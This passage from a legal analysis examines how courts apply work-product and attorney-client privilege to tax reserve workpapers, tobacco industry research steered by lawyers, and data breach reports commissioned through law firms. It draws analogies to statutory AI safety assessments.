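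The exclusion is hard to apply to a tax reserve. A company sets money aside only because the IRS might dispute its return. But once it has taken a doubtful position, accounting rules require it to calculate the reserve whether or not it expects to go to court.

### The split in *Textron*

The IRS audited Textron, a large aerospace and defence company, in 2003. It found that on nine occasions a Textron subsidiary had bought equipment from a foreign utility or transit operator and leased it back to the seller the same day. Such deals can be legitimate, but companies also use them to claim deductions that an untaxed owner cannot use. The IRS demanded all of Textron's tax workpapers for 2001. Textron had shown its spreadsheets to its auditor, Ernst & Young, and the trial judge held that this waived attorney-client privilege. He still let Textron withhold them as work product, because Textron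 would not have needed a tax reserve "but for" a possible dispute with the IRS.

In August 2009 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, sat en banc (with all its judges) and overturned that ruling by three votes to two. Boudin wrote for the majority that work-product protection covers work done for litigation, and that Textron had prepared these papers to support its accounts and satisfy its auditor. A Textron witness had conceded that the company had to include in the papers any new transaction carrying some tax exposure. Textron put the IRS's chance of success at 100 percent for some entries, and was very unlikely to go to court over those.

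Boudin also relied on the official commentary to the federal discovery rule, which excludes materials assembled "pursuant to public requirements unrelated to litigation". The commentary's drafters approved a decision denying protection to a truck driver's accident report. Federal transport rules required the report, though a lawsuit might well have followed the accident. An incident report required by an AI statute would be much more like the driver's report than Sequa's memo.

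In a dissent that Judge Lipez joined, Judge Juan Torruella accused the majority of abandoning the "because of" test while claiming to follow it. He wrote that the trial judge had found two purposes for the papers, one of which was to anticipate disputes with the IRS. He warned that any litigant could now obtain its opponent's private estimate of their lawsuit, a consequence the IRS had conceded at argument. He also said that the law required Textron to report only a total reserve and did not explicitly require a percentage for every item or the lawyers' notes explaining each one, so lawyers who feared disclosure could write less.

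Boudin had already answered the argument that companies would write less. He thought securities law and auditing rules ensured that companies would prepare such papers carefully "in their present form" whether or not courts protected them. Torruella's argument was stronger. Judge John Tunheim later found in *Wells Fargo & Co. v. U.S.* (2013) that the accounting standard then in force specifically required only a table of totals and an explanation of some timing issues, though he added that a company could hardly do a thorough analysis without writing something down. Financial reporting rules thus make some workpapers likely, but leave companies much of the choice about how frank to make them. Boudin's argument would be stronger for a safety statute that spelled out what an assessment must contain.

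### Disclosure to the auditor in *Deloitte*

Ten months after *Textron*, the D.C. Circuit took a different view in a tax dispute between the government and Dow Chemical. The government wanted three documents from Dow's auditor, Deloitte. The first was Deloitte's draft memo about a 1993 meeting where Dow's staff and outside counsel had discussed possible litigation over a partnership. The second was an analysis by a Dow accountant and an in-house lawyer, and the third was a tax opinion by outside counsel. Deloitte had told Dow it would not give an unqualified audit opinion without seeing the second and third documents.

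The government argued that the 1993 memo could not be work product, because an auditor wrote it for an audit. Chief Judge David Sentelle (2010), in *United States of America v. Deloitte LLP*, replied that a court must look at what the document contains. If it records counsel's thoughts about expected litigation, those thoughts remain protected no matter who wrote them down. The law firm Miller & Chevalier contrasts this with the First Circuit's focus on how the company meant to use the document. Sentelle thought the memo might well also include facts and analysis by non-lawyers, so instead of protecting all of it, he sent it back for in camera review to see whether Deloitte could release a redacted version.

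Sentelle then held that Dow had not waived protection for the other two documents. Disclosure waives work-product protection only if the material goes to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. Dow expected to fight the IRS, not Deloitte, and professional rules required Deloitte to keep its client's information confidential. Sentelle also worried that companies would seek less legal advice, or be less candid with auditors, if they could lose protection by giving auditors the documents they demanded. He distinguished a case in which MIT had lost protection for documents about its expenses by giving them to the Defense Department's audit agency, which belonged to MIT's most likely opponent in a dispute over expenses.

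By analogy, an AI developer could probably show its lawyers' analysis of a possible lawsuit to an outside safety auditor without losing work-product protection, if the auditor was firmly bound to keep it confidential. Giving the same analysis to a regulator that could fine the developer would be much riskier. A vague promise of confidentiality from the regulator would not help, because the D.C. Circuit had earlier found a government assurance of secrecy "to the extent possible" too weak.

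### Courts since 2010

McGuireWoods notes that the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Textron* in 2010, which left the rule in place in the First Circuit. Other courts have mostly been skeptical of it. Sentelle wrote that Torruella had made "a strong argument", and Steptoe, a law firm, quotes the court in *Salem Financial* as "sympathetic" to protecting tax reserve documents. The Ninth Circuit also uses the "because of" test for work product, and has protected documents that serve two purposes when the litigation purpose "so permeates" the other that a court cannot separate them.

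The Second Circuit narrowed Leval's exclusion in a case about Georg Schaeffler's industrial group. In July 2008 the group offered to buy shares in the German company Continental. Lehman Brothers announced its bankruptcy two days before the offer closed. Far more shareholders accepted than the group had wanted, and it had to refinance €11 billion of borrowing. Ernst & Young wrote a memo on the American tax consequences. The trial judge, Gabriel Gorenstein, ordered it disclosed because any rational businessman would have wanted the same advice even if no dispute was expected. Judge Ralph Winter (2015), in *Schaeffler v. USA*, thought that this reasoning left almost nothing protected. He saw no sense in asking what advice the group would have wanted if no dispute was expected, because a transaction so large and legally doubtful was bound to attract the IRS. He also found that no professional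 standard or tax rule required such "highly detailed, litigation-focused analysis".

The exclusion still matters where a company had ordinary reasons to investigate. Spiro and Mogul (2015) describe an earlier ruling by Gorenstein on Bank of China's internal investigations. He accepted that a letter threatening a claim had prompted them, but the bank had to show that it would not have prepared similar materials without the threat, and it did not. Courts often deny protection to data breach reports for the same reason.

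Tunheim's ruling on Wells Fargo took a middle course. The bank had identified sixteen uncertain tax positions for 2007 and 2008, and the accounting standard required two steps for each. First, the bank had to decide whether it would more likely than not win if it litigated all the way to the U.S. Supreme Court. If not, it had to reserve the whole benefit, so the research credit in the invented example would need a reserve of $6 million instead of $4.5 million. If it expected to win, it then estimated the largest benefit it had a better than even chance of keeping in a settlement.

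According to Mondaq's *Focus on Tax Controversy and Litigation July 2013* (2013), Wells Fargo had to disclose which positions it considered uncertain, how it had identified them and the underlying facts, but it could withhold its analysis under the two steps. The judge released the list because "mere identification" of positions was "too far removed from any litigation", as quoted in another Mondaq article. The result is sensible but hard to reconcile with Leval's exclusion. Tunheim had found that a company must assume litigation when it does the analysis, even if it expects none, so the bank would apparently have had to do much the same analysis anyway.

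In 2025, the Sixth Circuit ruled for FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and agreed with *Deloitte* about auditors. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2025) reports that FirstEnergy's disclosures to its auditor did not waive work-product protection, because the auditor was not an adversary.

### A safety assessment required by statute

No court has applied either approach to an AI safety assessment, so the comparison is only an analogy. Suppose a statute requires a developer to assess a model before release. The assessment contains test results, the engineers' judgment of whether the safeguards are adequate, and a paragraph in which counsel estimates a 40 percent chance of losing a lawsuit.

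Under *Textron*, probably none of this would be work product. The developer wrote the assessment to comply with the statute, and Boudin held that legal thinking by lawyers is not enough to protect a document. A separate memo planning the defence of the lawsuit would still qualify. Under *Deloitte*, a judge would probably black out counsel's paragraph and release the test results, which would have existed in the same form even if nobody had expected litigation. The judge should also release the engineers' judgment, since the statute calls for it. The developer might cite *Schaeffler* and argue that a model this dangerous was bound to attract lawsuits, but the analysis Winter protected there was not required by any rule.

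The choice between *Textron* and *Deloitte* therefore matters less for safety than for tax. A tax reserve is a prediction about a legal dispute, so the IRS can hardly see how a company reached it without seeing the lawyers' opinion. A safety regulator, however, can learn how often a safeguard failed without knowing how counsel rates the developer's chances in court. *Deloitte* leaves developers more room to protect a document by having lawyers direct its drafting, because a judge may be unable to separate an engineer's risk rating from legal analysis that counsel has put in the same sentence. Under *Textron*, a developer would gain nothing by mixing the two. Under either approach, it might still claim attorney-client privilege over an assessment that it was required to keep but had shown to nobody, and the KBR rulings would give that claim some support.

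### What the IRS chose to ask for

The IRS has long asked for less than the courts might allow. It already had a policy of limiting its requests for auditors' own workpapers before 1984, when the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a special protection for them. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the IRS began to demand these papers from companies that had used certain listed types of tax shelter. If a company had used only one, the IRS asked for the papers on that transaction. If it had used several, as Textron had, the IRS asked for the whole year's papers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the IRS's view is that its restraint had never depended on the papers being work product.

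For tax years from 2010, the IRS required large corporations to file a schedule of uncertain tax positions with their returns. A company had to describe each position briefly and rank the positions by the size of their reserves, but it did not have to state the reserves or its chance of winning. The IRS first proposed asking for the maximum tax at stake on each position, but dropped the idea after companies objected. It also said it would generally not treat a company's disclosure of a privileged document to its auditor as a waiver of privilege.

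On the invented figures, the agency would learn about the research credit, the lease and the travel deduction, in that order. The ranking reveals a little of the lawyers' thinking, because the credit comes first even though more tax is at stake on the lease. A more serious weakness is that the company decides which positions are uncertain enough to need a reserve. Wells Fargo analysed only the sixteen it had identified, although Tunheim thought the accounting standard seemed to cover every tax position. A safety law that required developers to list only the risks they considered significant would have the same weakness. It could avoid this by specifying which test results they must report.

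## Tobacco research run by lawyers

The tax cases were about who could read existing documents, but in the American cigarette industry, lawyers also influenced which studies scientists did and which reports they wrote. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2006), a racketeering case brought by the federal government, Judge Gladys Kessler found after a nine-month trial that the companies had deceived the public about smoking for decades. She found that lawyers were central to the scheme. They told scientists what research to do and avoid, vetted papers, and made baseless claims of privilege. The D.C. Circuit upheld nearly all of her ruling on liability in 2009, though it dismissed two industry bodies from the case.

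Nobody has proved similar conduct by an AI developer. The cigarette companies also had no statutory duty to publish safety assessments like those AI laws now require, so no court asked whether lawyers had softened a mandated document. But the companies' internal papers describe the lawyers' methods in unusual detail. Many became public through an earlier lawsuit that Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota filed in 1994.

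### Choosing which studies to fund

In January 1954, after well-publicised studies linked smoking to disease, most of the large tobacco companies placed a newspaper advertisement called "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". They promised to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health" through a joint body, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. An advisory board of outside scientists reviewed its grant applications. By 1996 the council had given about $282 million to some 1,100 researchers.

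From about 1966 to 1990 the council also ran "special projects" with a separate budget. The companies' litigation lawyers chose these projects, and the advisory board did not review them, although the council's scientific director had to find that each had scientific merit. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999), written by lawyers who represented Minnesota at trial, quotes a document from the cigarette maker Liggett, according to which a project the director disliked "became a lawyers' special project". The paper argues that the companies used special projects for research that might show smoking to be harmful, and claimed privilege over the results.

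The Minnesota court appointed Mark Gehan as special master, an official who does part of a judge's work, to examine the privilege claims. In his *Report of Special Master* (1997), he concluded that the companies' general counsel and their representatives had complete control of the council's special projects and had picked them "for their favorable prospects" in lawsuits, hearings and public relations. He did not find that anyone had falsified results. Several researchers swore that nobody had interfered with their work, the companies claimed no privilege over the results, and Gehan saw no evidence that anyone had used these projects to suppress findings. Published papers were supposed to carry the words "Special Project", but he doubted that anyone outside the industry would realise that the advisory board had not sponsored the work.

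Each study could therefore be honest while the published research as a whole was slanted. If lawyers reviewed 20 proposals and funded only the 8 they expected to help in court, readers would see 8 competent papers and never hear of the other 12 proposals. An AI developer's lawyers could get the same effect, without altering any results, by approving only the evaluations they expected a model to pass.

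Gehan found that the companies had successfully defended the ordinary grant programme. Papers released the following year raise some doubt about that. According to one quoted by Ciresi and colleagues, proposals that seemed "dangerous" went for a time to a law firm before the advisory board evaluated them, and some apparently never reached the board. The proposals of greatest concern included inhalation studies on hamsters and work on prenatal nicotine exposure in rats. Gehan already knew that lawyers had reviewed some nicotine proposals between 1978 and 1982, but the council's lawyer had told him the advice concerned antitrust law. Another paper describes council staff screening out potentially harmful applications, but it is weaker evidence because it predicted what plaintiffs might argue.

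Judge H. Lee Sarokin had earlier taken a harsher view of the special projects. After reading selected papers in camera in a New Jersey case, he wrote in a 1992 opinion reproduced by PBS that they contained "the most explicit admissions" of a continuing fraud. An appeals court overturned his ruling on procedural grounds and gave the case to another judge because of his remarks about the industry. The plaintiffs' law firm then asked to withdraw before any court had settled the privilege claims.

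### Sending science to the legal department

Alan Rodgman, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, began writing reports on the health hazards of smoking in the 1950s. By 1962 he thought the evidence against cigarette smoke was "overwhelming". He titled one 1955 report "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", and nothing on its title page indicated that he had written it for lawyers. In its privilege log, the company left out the title and described the report as confidential information that a scientist had prepared at the legal department's request, to help with advice on "a smoking and health issue". Minnesota's lawyers first read it 43 years after he wrote it.

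Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 19,000 documents about scientific research, roughly 40 percent of all its claims. More than 2,500 were reports by Frank Colby, a scientist who the company said was acting as a consultant to its lawyers. Minnesota's lawyers asked Colby whether he had really analysed the literature for the whole company. He answered that the analysis "was channeled through the lawyers". Ciresi and colleagues treat this as an admission that the lawyers were only a conduit. A consultant to the lawyers might have given the same answer, however, so it is not conclusive.

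Gehan's argument against such claims did not depend on anyone's motives. The Liggett papers he read included letters in which the research department forwarded scientific information to the general counsel's office. He thought these letters were never privileged because nobody was asking for or giving legal advice.

Brown & Williamson, another manufacturer, had a more deliberate plan for the research it received from its British affiliate, British American Tobacco (BAT). In November 1979 its corporate counsel, Kendrick Wells, sent Ernest Pepples, the vice president for law, what Gehan describes as a plan to "wrap scientific information in attorney-client privilege". BAT would send its documents "without attempting to distinguish which were and which were not litigation documents". Wells was proposing a permanent route for everything, whereas Google's employees decided one email at a time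 whether to copy in a lawyer. An outsider can hardly separate routine research from litigation papers later if they arrive together. Gehan concludes only that it "appears" that lawyers "may have controlled research" through manoeuvres meant to create privileges.

Fear of lawsuits also affected what the companies told the public. In 1980 BAT considered admitting that smoking causes disease, because hardly any independent scientists or doctors believed its denials. An internal paper cited the "severe constraint of the American legal position" as a reason not to, and the proposal apparently went no further.

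### Research that nobody did or wrote up

In 1998 Minnesota obtained a history of Reynolds's research compiled by the company's outside law firm, Jones Day. According to the history, the law department or research managers sometimes went beyond "wordsmithing" reports and stopped them altogether. In 1953 the scientist Claude Teague surveyed the cancer literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. By his account, the law department advised against circulating the survey. He believed that the general counsel, Henry Ramm, had advised the company to collect and destroy the copies, though some survived.

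In the mid-1960s Jim Fredrickson was trying to identify nitrosamines, a group of carcinogens, in smoke. Someone, whom Ciresi and colleagues do not identify, told him to leave his work in his laboratory notebooks and not to write a final report. These are recollections, but Reynolds's lawyers wrote them down and had no reason to make them sound worse. An opponent could have demanded Fredrickson's measurements only if she knew the notebooks existed.

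A 1980 memo by William Dunn, a Philip Morris scientist, explains most clearly why lawyers might discourage a study. He wrote that the effect of nicotine on the brain was "where our attorneys least want us to be", and gave two reasons. The companies had long defended themselves in lawsuits by saying they knew of no link between smoking and disease, which was easier if their laboratories did no biological work. Research that treated nicotine as a drug might also help the Food and Drug Administration gain power over cigarettes. Dunn expected the lawyers to let the nicotine work continue only as a "clandestine effort". He was reporting their advice second-hand, but he wrote at the time and was involved in the research.

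The evidence is weaker for the best-known cancellation. Philip Morris closed a nicotine laboratory programme in 1984 and dismissed Victor DeNoble, who worked on it. A document by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon suggests the firm's criticism of the research prompted both decisions. But it dates the criticism to July, after the dismissal in the spring, and says no internal paper gave the reasons.

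Executives suppressed some of the research themselves. Company heads apparently had a "gentleman's agreement" not to do biological research in-house. Reynolds opened an animal laboratory in 1967, then closed it in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. According to a BAT memo, Reynolds closed it because Philip Morris's president had complained, but Reynolds said it did so for business reasons. Gehan found in 1998 that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of an agreement.

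### Sorting 230,000 privilege claims

In May 1997 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick, who was hearing the Minnesota case, calculated that checking every withheld document for five minutes would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of one lawyer's time. That figure is based on 150,000 documents, the number that the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firms Must Turn Over More Documents* gave that month. The total later rose to about 230,000, which would take more than nine years at the same rate.

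Fitzpatrick therefore had the documents sorted by subject. The companies declined to suggest categories, so he adopted the plaintiffs' list of 14, and the companies decided which documents belonged in each. Gehan read a random sample from every category. When the companies learned which documents he had drawn, they withdrew many of their privilege claims on them, but he kept those documents in the sample so that the withdrawals would not distort it. Either side could add documents for discussion, and the companies could also argue to him privately. He then recommended one ruling for each category.

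In February 1998 Gehan recommended upholding the claims in ten categories and rejecting them in four. The four covered scientific research, special projects, public statements on health, and a group of documents that other courts had refused to protect or that the plaintiffs had singled out. Chief Judge Toussaint (2000), in *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc*, gives most of the final numbers, and the Liggett figure comes from Ciresi and colleagues:

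| Documents | Number | Why the companies lost the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Four rejected categories | about 39,000 | Not privileged, or within the crime-fraud exception |
| American Tobacco papers | 1,114 | Penalty for defying court orders |
| Nicotine and addiction papers in the wrong categories | 458 | Penalty for misfiling |
| Liggett papers, decided earlier | 834 | Not privileged, crime-fraud, and a penalty for abuse |

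The 39,000 documents were about 17 percent of the 230,000. About 37,000 came from American companies and 2,000 from British ones. A contemporary report, the Minnesota Daily's *State wants judge to allow release of tobacco documents*, put the total at more than 240,000 rather than 230,000.

Sampling produced errors in both directions. In the earlier Liggett round, Gehan rejected the privilege claims for all 187 science documents after choosing a sample of nine, one of which he could not find. A privileged letter could easily have lost its protection because of the papers filed with it. Fitzpatrick accepted that risk as a penalty for the companies' abuse of privilege. In the other direction, the 458 misfiled papers would have stayed secret if the plaintiffs had not searched the privilege logs for "nicotine" and "addiction".

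The companies appealed repeatedly. In March, the Minnesota Supreme Court temporarily blocked the release of the documents (Stawicki, 1998, *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents*), but it turned the companies down a week later. It called document-by-document review a practical impossibility but did not decide whether the category method was proper. The U.S. Supreme Court refused a further stay on 6 April, and the companies handed over the documents. They settled the case in May, before the jury reached a verdict.

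Congress put all but 39 of the American companies' 37,000 documents online, so by 2000 the dispute over those was moot. For the rest, Toussaint held that the method had given the companies due process, relying partly on the finding that they had made plainly unjustified claims. An AI developer with a better record could argue more convincingly for individual review. But other courts have also used samples. In litigation against the drug company Merck, a special master reviewed a representative sample from about 30,000 documents, according to the court's *Order & Reasons*.

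### Why the crime-fraud exception applied

In May 1997 Fitzpatrick ruled that there was enough evidence to invoke the exception, because the companies appeared to have used lawyers to further a fraud. He cautioned that he had not decided whether a fraud had occurred. He reasoned that the companies had promised the public honest research, and that any manufacturer must investigate its product and warn customers of dangers. In his view, they could not claim privilege for unfavorable research while advertising favorable research.

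Gehan then asked whether the companies had probably engaged in crime or fraud, and whether their lawyers' work had furthered it or was closely related to it. Most courts require less proof than that, but he defined fraud broadly, including failing to do appropriate safety research and failing to warn. He also did not require every element of traditional fraud, because a Minnesota consumer law prohibited deceptive sales practices even if nobody was deceived.

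Failure to do research alone looks more like negligence than fraud, and treating it as fraud would threaten privilege at any company that does little testing. Gehan's conclusion is stronger because he combined that failure with the companies' repeated assurances that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. An AI developer whose lawyers cancel a test may only have been careless, but if it then tells the public that it has found no sign of the danger, it comes closer to what the cigarette companies did. A statute requiring the test would also give a court a clearer duty to enforce than a 1954 advertisement and general product law. The parties in the Meta litigation dispute how far the exception covers lawyers' edits to research.

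Gehan's other ground, that many papers were never privileged, would be easier to apply to AI because a court could accept it without finding that anyone lied. If research directors had chosen the safety studies, he wrote, their papers would have been open to discovery. He saw no reason to protect the same papers because lawyers had chosen the studies instead. Imwinkelried and McCall, in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, criticise him for relying only on traditional privilege doctrine and neglecting the public interest in product-safety research.

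### The companies' defence

The companies had a serious argument for involving lawyers. Since 1954, at least one of them had always been facing a smoking lawsuit, and their lawyers needed to understand the science and find expert witnesses to defend those suits. Federal agencies and Congress were also examining advertising, warning labels and ingredients. McDermott, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, points out that the tobacco suits concerned questions of regulation and cost that the public had debated for decades. A Philip Morris lawyer said that the disputed memos contained lawyers' views of the strengths and weaknesses of the case, which work-product protection is meant to cover.

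They also defended the research itself. Grants from the council led to about 6,100 publications, some of which linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema, and the Surgeon General's reports cited more than 250 of them. The council's lawyer, Edwin Jacob, said the companies had paid outsiders because nobody would have trusted favourable results from their own laboratories. That is a good reason to fund independent work, but it does not explain why the companies did so little research of their own. Gehan thought this was unlikely to be a coincidence.

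The companies also complained that the plaintiffs had "cherry-picked" incriminating papers. Gehan replied that the companies had not produced internal papers to show that the selection was unrepresentative. He accepted much of their case for confidentiality. In the Liggett round, he upheld privilege for lawyers' discussions of pending lawsuits and their responses to proposed advertising rules, but not for their letters recommending research for funding.

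## Data breach reports commissioned by law firms

At R.J. Reynolds, lawyers sometimes stopped scientists from finishing a report. Many lawyers who handle data breaches now describe stopping a report before it is finished as normal practice. They often blame a 2020 ruling that required the bank Capital One to give the people suing it a breach report its lawyers had commissioned.

### Capital One and Mandiant

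In November 2015 Capital One signed a general contract with Mandiant, a company that investigates computer intrusions, so that it could respond quickly to a breach. Its January 2019 order under that contract bought 285 hours of support in case of a breach, according to FBT Gibbons' *What's in your report?*, and required Mandiant to write a final report with recommendations for repairs. The bank paid from a fund it called "business critical".

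That July, Capital One confirmed that somebody had stolen the personal data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on 20 July, and on 24 July the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. The services and payment terms stayed the same, but Mandiant would now take direction from Debevoise and deliver its report to the law firm. An addendum on 26 July added penetration testing, in which investigators try to break into the systems.

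Mandiant issued its report on 4 September. Debevoise received it first, and it then went to Capital One's legal department, its board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an outside accountant. The bank paid for the work from a retainer Mandiant already held, and then from the bank's own cybersecurity budget. In December, it relabelled the costs as legal expenses (Willkie, 2020).

Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. Magistrate Judge John Anderson of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ruled against the bank in May 2020, and Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the ruling in June (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). Trenga applied a version of the "because of" test, which he split into two questions. The first was whether a lawsuit was a real likelihood when Mandiant did the work, and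 it plainly was. The second was whether Mandiant would have written essentially the same report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Capital One had to prove that Mandiant would not have, and it failed to do so.

The bank argued that a report written for business purposes would have focused on repairs, while Debevoise needed to know about causes that affected legal liability. Trenga called this argument "hollow". The old order and the new agreement described identical services, and Mandiant would have had to investigate causes under either. Capital One also produced a short report by its own security staff to show what an ordinary investigation looked like, but Trenga saw no reason to think Mandiant would have written anything similar. He treated the wide distribution of Mandiant's report as evidence that the bank needed it for business, and did not decide whether sharing it had also waived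 protection. Capital One did not appeal, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure*.

The ruling is narrower than its reputation, because it concerned only work product and depended on two nearly identical contracts of a kind that few companies would now sign. Capital One warned that companies would respond either by no longer keeping an investigator on retainer or by hiring an unfamiliar one after each breach. Trenga answered in a footnote that they could use different vendors, different scopes of work or different teams. Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026) still calls the choice a "Catch-22", because an investigator who already knows a company's systems can contain an attack faster, but the earlier work counts against the claim of privilege. The argument is correct, though Debevoise has an interest in making it because it designed the arrangement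 that failed.

### Parallel technical and legal investigations

The idea of separate teams came from a case about the retailer Target. After a breach in 2013, the payment card companies required an investigation by an investigator they had certified, and Target accepted that the plaintiffs could have the results. A second team worked for Target's lawyers, who needed to understand the breach to advise the company. In 2015 a federal court in Minnesota privately reviewed disputed documents and upheld Target's claim of protection over the second investigation.

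The law firm Clark Hill made a similar argument when a client, Guo Wengui, sued it after a cyberattack on the firm. It said that one security company had investigated for business reasons, and that its outside lawyers had hired another because they expected litigation. In January 2021 a federal judge in Washington found no evidence that the first company had done any work on the incident. The second company's report was therefore the only real one, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI. Clifford Chance's *New federal district court decision continues trend* (2021) quotes the finding that Clark Hill had "papered the arrangement" to prevent disclosure.

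The judge also rejected attorney-client privilege. The report's many recommendations for better security suggested that Clark Hill had wanted the investigators' expertise, not legal advice. The same distinction applies to accountants under *Kovel*. Courts in Washington have to follow Kavanaugh's significant-purpose test, so even this looser test does not seem to protect a technical report to which the lawyers contributed little.

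Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores and petrol stations, received two security alerts in May 2019. Bracewell's *Privilege Dwindles for Data Breach Reports* recounts that the company hired outside counsel the same day, and counsel immediately hired Kroll to investigate. Kroll's task was to find out the "character and scope" of the incident, according to JD Supra's *Error No Privilege Found*. In July 2021 a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered Rutter's to produce Kroll's report. Kroll had worked alongside the company's IT staff and given the report directly to the company, which paid Kroll itself. The contract also suggested that counsel did not yet know whether a breach had happened, and the court reasoned that a company that does not know this is not yet anticipating a lawsuit over a breach.

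Some companies succeeded in keeping these reports from disclosure. In 2017 a court protected a Mandiant report on a breach at Experian, a credit-reporting company, which had given its own response team only a redacted version. In 2021 another court protected IBM's work for the hotel company Marriott, although it included security recommendations, because IBM was helping the lawyers with what the judge called a "precise, limited problem". But companies lost more often. McDonald Hopkins' *Leonard v. McMenamins* describes a 2023 case in which the judge read the investigators' reports privately and ordered the company to hand them over. In 2024 a New Jersey court counted it against Samsung that the company had taken a large part in its investigator's work and circulated the analysis widely.

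### Rulings of 2025 and 2026

The most important recent decisions on breach reports come from Australia. Between August and October 2022, intruders took customer data from the health insurer Medibank. Medibank's lawyers hired the consultancy Deloitte, which wrote three reports. Australian law protects such reports only if their dominant purpose was legal advice or litigation, a stricter test than Kavanaugh's. In March 2025, Rofe (2025), in *McClure v Medibank Private Limited [2025] FCA 167*, found that the reports did not qualify. Clayton Utz's *Hand em' over! Lessons from Medibank on maintaining legal professional privilege* explains that the evidence suggested the board wanted an "unvarnished view of what had occurred".

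Allens' *Mixed results in Medibank class action on privilege claims over investigation reports* (2025) reports that Rofe did accept Medibank's privilege claims over technical communications and reports from CrowdStrike, a security company. Technical work that really was for the lawyers can therefore stay privileged even when a more general review for the board does not.

Rofe held that even if one of the Deloitte reports had been privileged, Medibank had waived the privilege by telling the stock exchange that it was carrying out Deloitte's recommendations. A company that wants to keep a report secret therefore has a reason not to tell investors that it is acting on the report.

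In 2026 three appeal judges unanimously refused Medibank permission to appeal, according to Mondaq's *Briefing note Medibank Private Limited v McClure [2026] FCAFC 38*. Clifford Chance's *Legal Professional Privilege and Investigation Reports after Medibank v McClure* (2026) concludes that neither a report's label nor the involvement of outside lawyers will decide whether it is privileged. Medibank's *2022 cybercrime event* says that the company must give the breach reports to the people suing it, under an agreed confidentiality regime.

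American defence lawyers are more hopeful about the Sixth Circuit's 2025 ruling for FirstEnergy, although that case concerned bribery rather than a breach. The Legal Intelligencer's *How 'FirstEnergy' Could Shape Privilege Battles in Post-Breach Litigation, Part 3* (2026) argues that the ruling protects breach investigations that serve both legal and business purposes. But the article quotes the ruling's condition that the company would not have generated the material "in substantially similar form" without the threat of litigation. Capital One lost on that question. FirstEnergy could meet the condition more easily because companies do not normally keep bribery investigators on retainer.

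The article advises lawyers to take an active part in "reviewing and shaping deliverables", so that a judge will see their role was real. Debevoise advises leaving repairs out of the investigator's scope. Baker Donelson's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month 2025* (2025) suggests a separate summary if regulators, boards or the public need one. This advice is reasonable for a client facing a lawsuit, but if courts protect a report because lawyers influenced it, the reports most likely to stay secret are also the ones that lawyers have changed most.

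### Sixty-nine interviews

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is the main study of how these rulings affect practice. It is based on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. Insurers that cover cyberattacks keep panels of approved law firms, and the researchers contacted all ten firms that appeared on more than two of 24 public panels. They also contacted firms known for breach work, heads of cybersecurity practices at large law firms, and people whom interviewees recommended.

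The researchers interviewed lawyers at 70 percent of the law firms with ties to more than two major insurers, and investigators at 65 percent of the comparable security companies. These interviews cover the work that insurers pay for well. The researchers did not interview companies' in-house general counsel, who typically do not specialise in breaches.

The three researchers did not record the interviews, because early conversations showed that recording would make people uncomfortable or drive them away. At least two of the researchers attended each interview, and one took notes. They later sent every participant a summary of their findings, which led to several minor changes. They also coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions.

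Several of the practices that interviewees described follow directly from the rulings:

| What a court counted against the company | Case | What lawyers said they do about it |
|---|---|---|
| It already had a contract with the investigator | Capital One | Hire a new investigator after the breach, or sign a new contract with a separate team |
| It paid from its cybersecurity budget | Capital One | Pay from the legal budget, or through the law firm |
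| Many people received the report | Capital One, Clark Hill | Limit the findings to a few decision-makers |
| The report recommended repairs | Clark Hill | Leave recommendations out, or give them orally |
| The investigator worked closely with IT staff | Rutter's | Require that communications go through counsel |

None of the lawyers used Target's method of running two parallel investigations to protect privilege, mostly because they thought it unnecessary and too expensive. One said that people had misread the *Target* case, and that two investigations were useful only when the card companies required one of them anyway.

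### Reports never written, and reports edited

All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage investigators to write a final report. About half said their standard practice was to tell investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that clients received written reports in 75 percent of cases before the Capital One ruling and now receive them in at most 25 percent. An investigator estimated that counsel asked for a formal report in under 5 percent of cases, "because in such a report we would have to document all ..."

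Lawyers often decided whether to commission a report based on what the investigators had found. They were more willing if the company's security had been good, and less willing if it had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One asked for a full report only when the thieves had taken no personal information, since there was then no risk that anybody would see the report. The reports that exist therefore tend to make companies look better than they are, even if every sentence in them is true. The cigarette companies' special projects had a similar bias, though lawyers selected those studies before anyone knew the results.

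Almost every lawyer said that when investigators did write a report, lawyers helped to draft it. One gave the instruction "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to say that a particular server was vulnerable.

The lawyers had reasons for some of this. Early theories about a breach are often wrong. In one case a chief executive decided that the attackers had come in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the attack had begun before anyone compromised that machine. In a preliminary report, an investigator accused the client of "a pervasive culture of non-compliance", which someone examining computer logs is poorly placed to judge. A lawyer can fairly strike that phrase. But whether a server was vulnerable is a technical question, and the next engineer who works on that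 server needs the answer.

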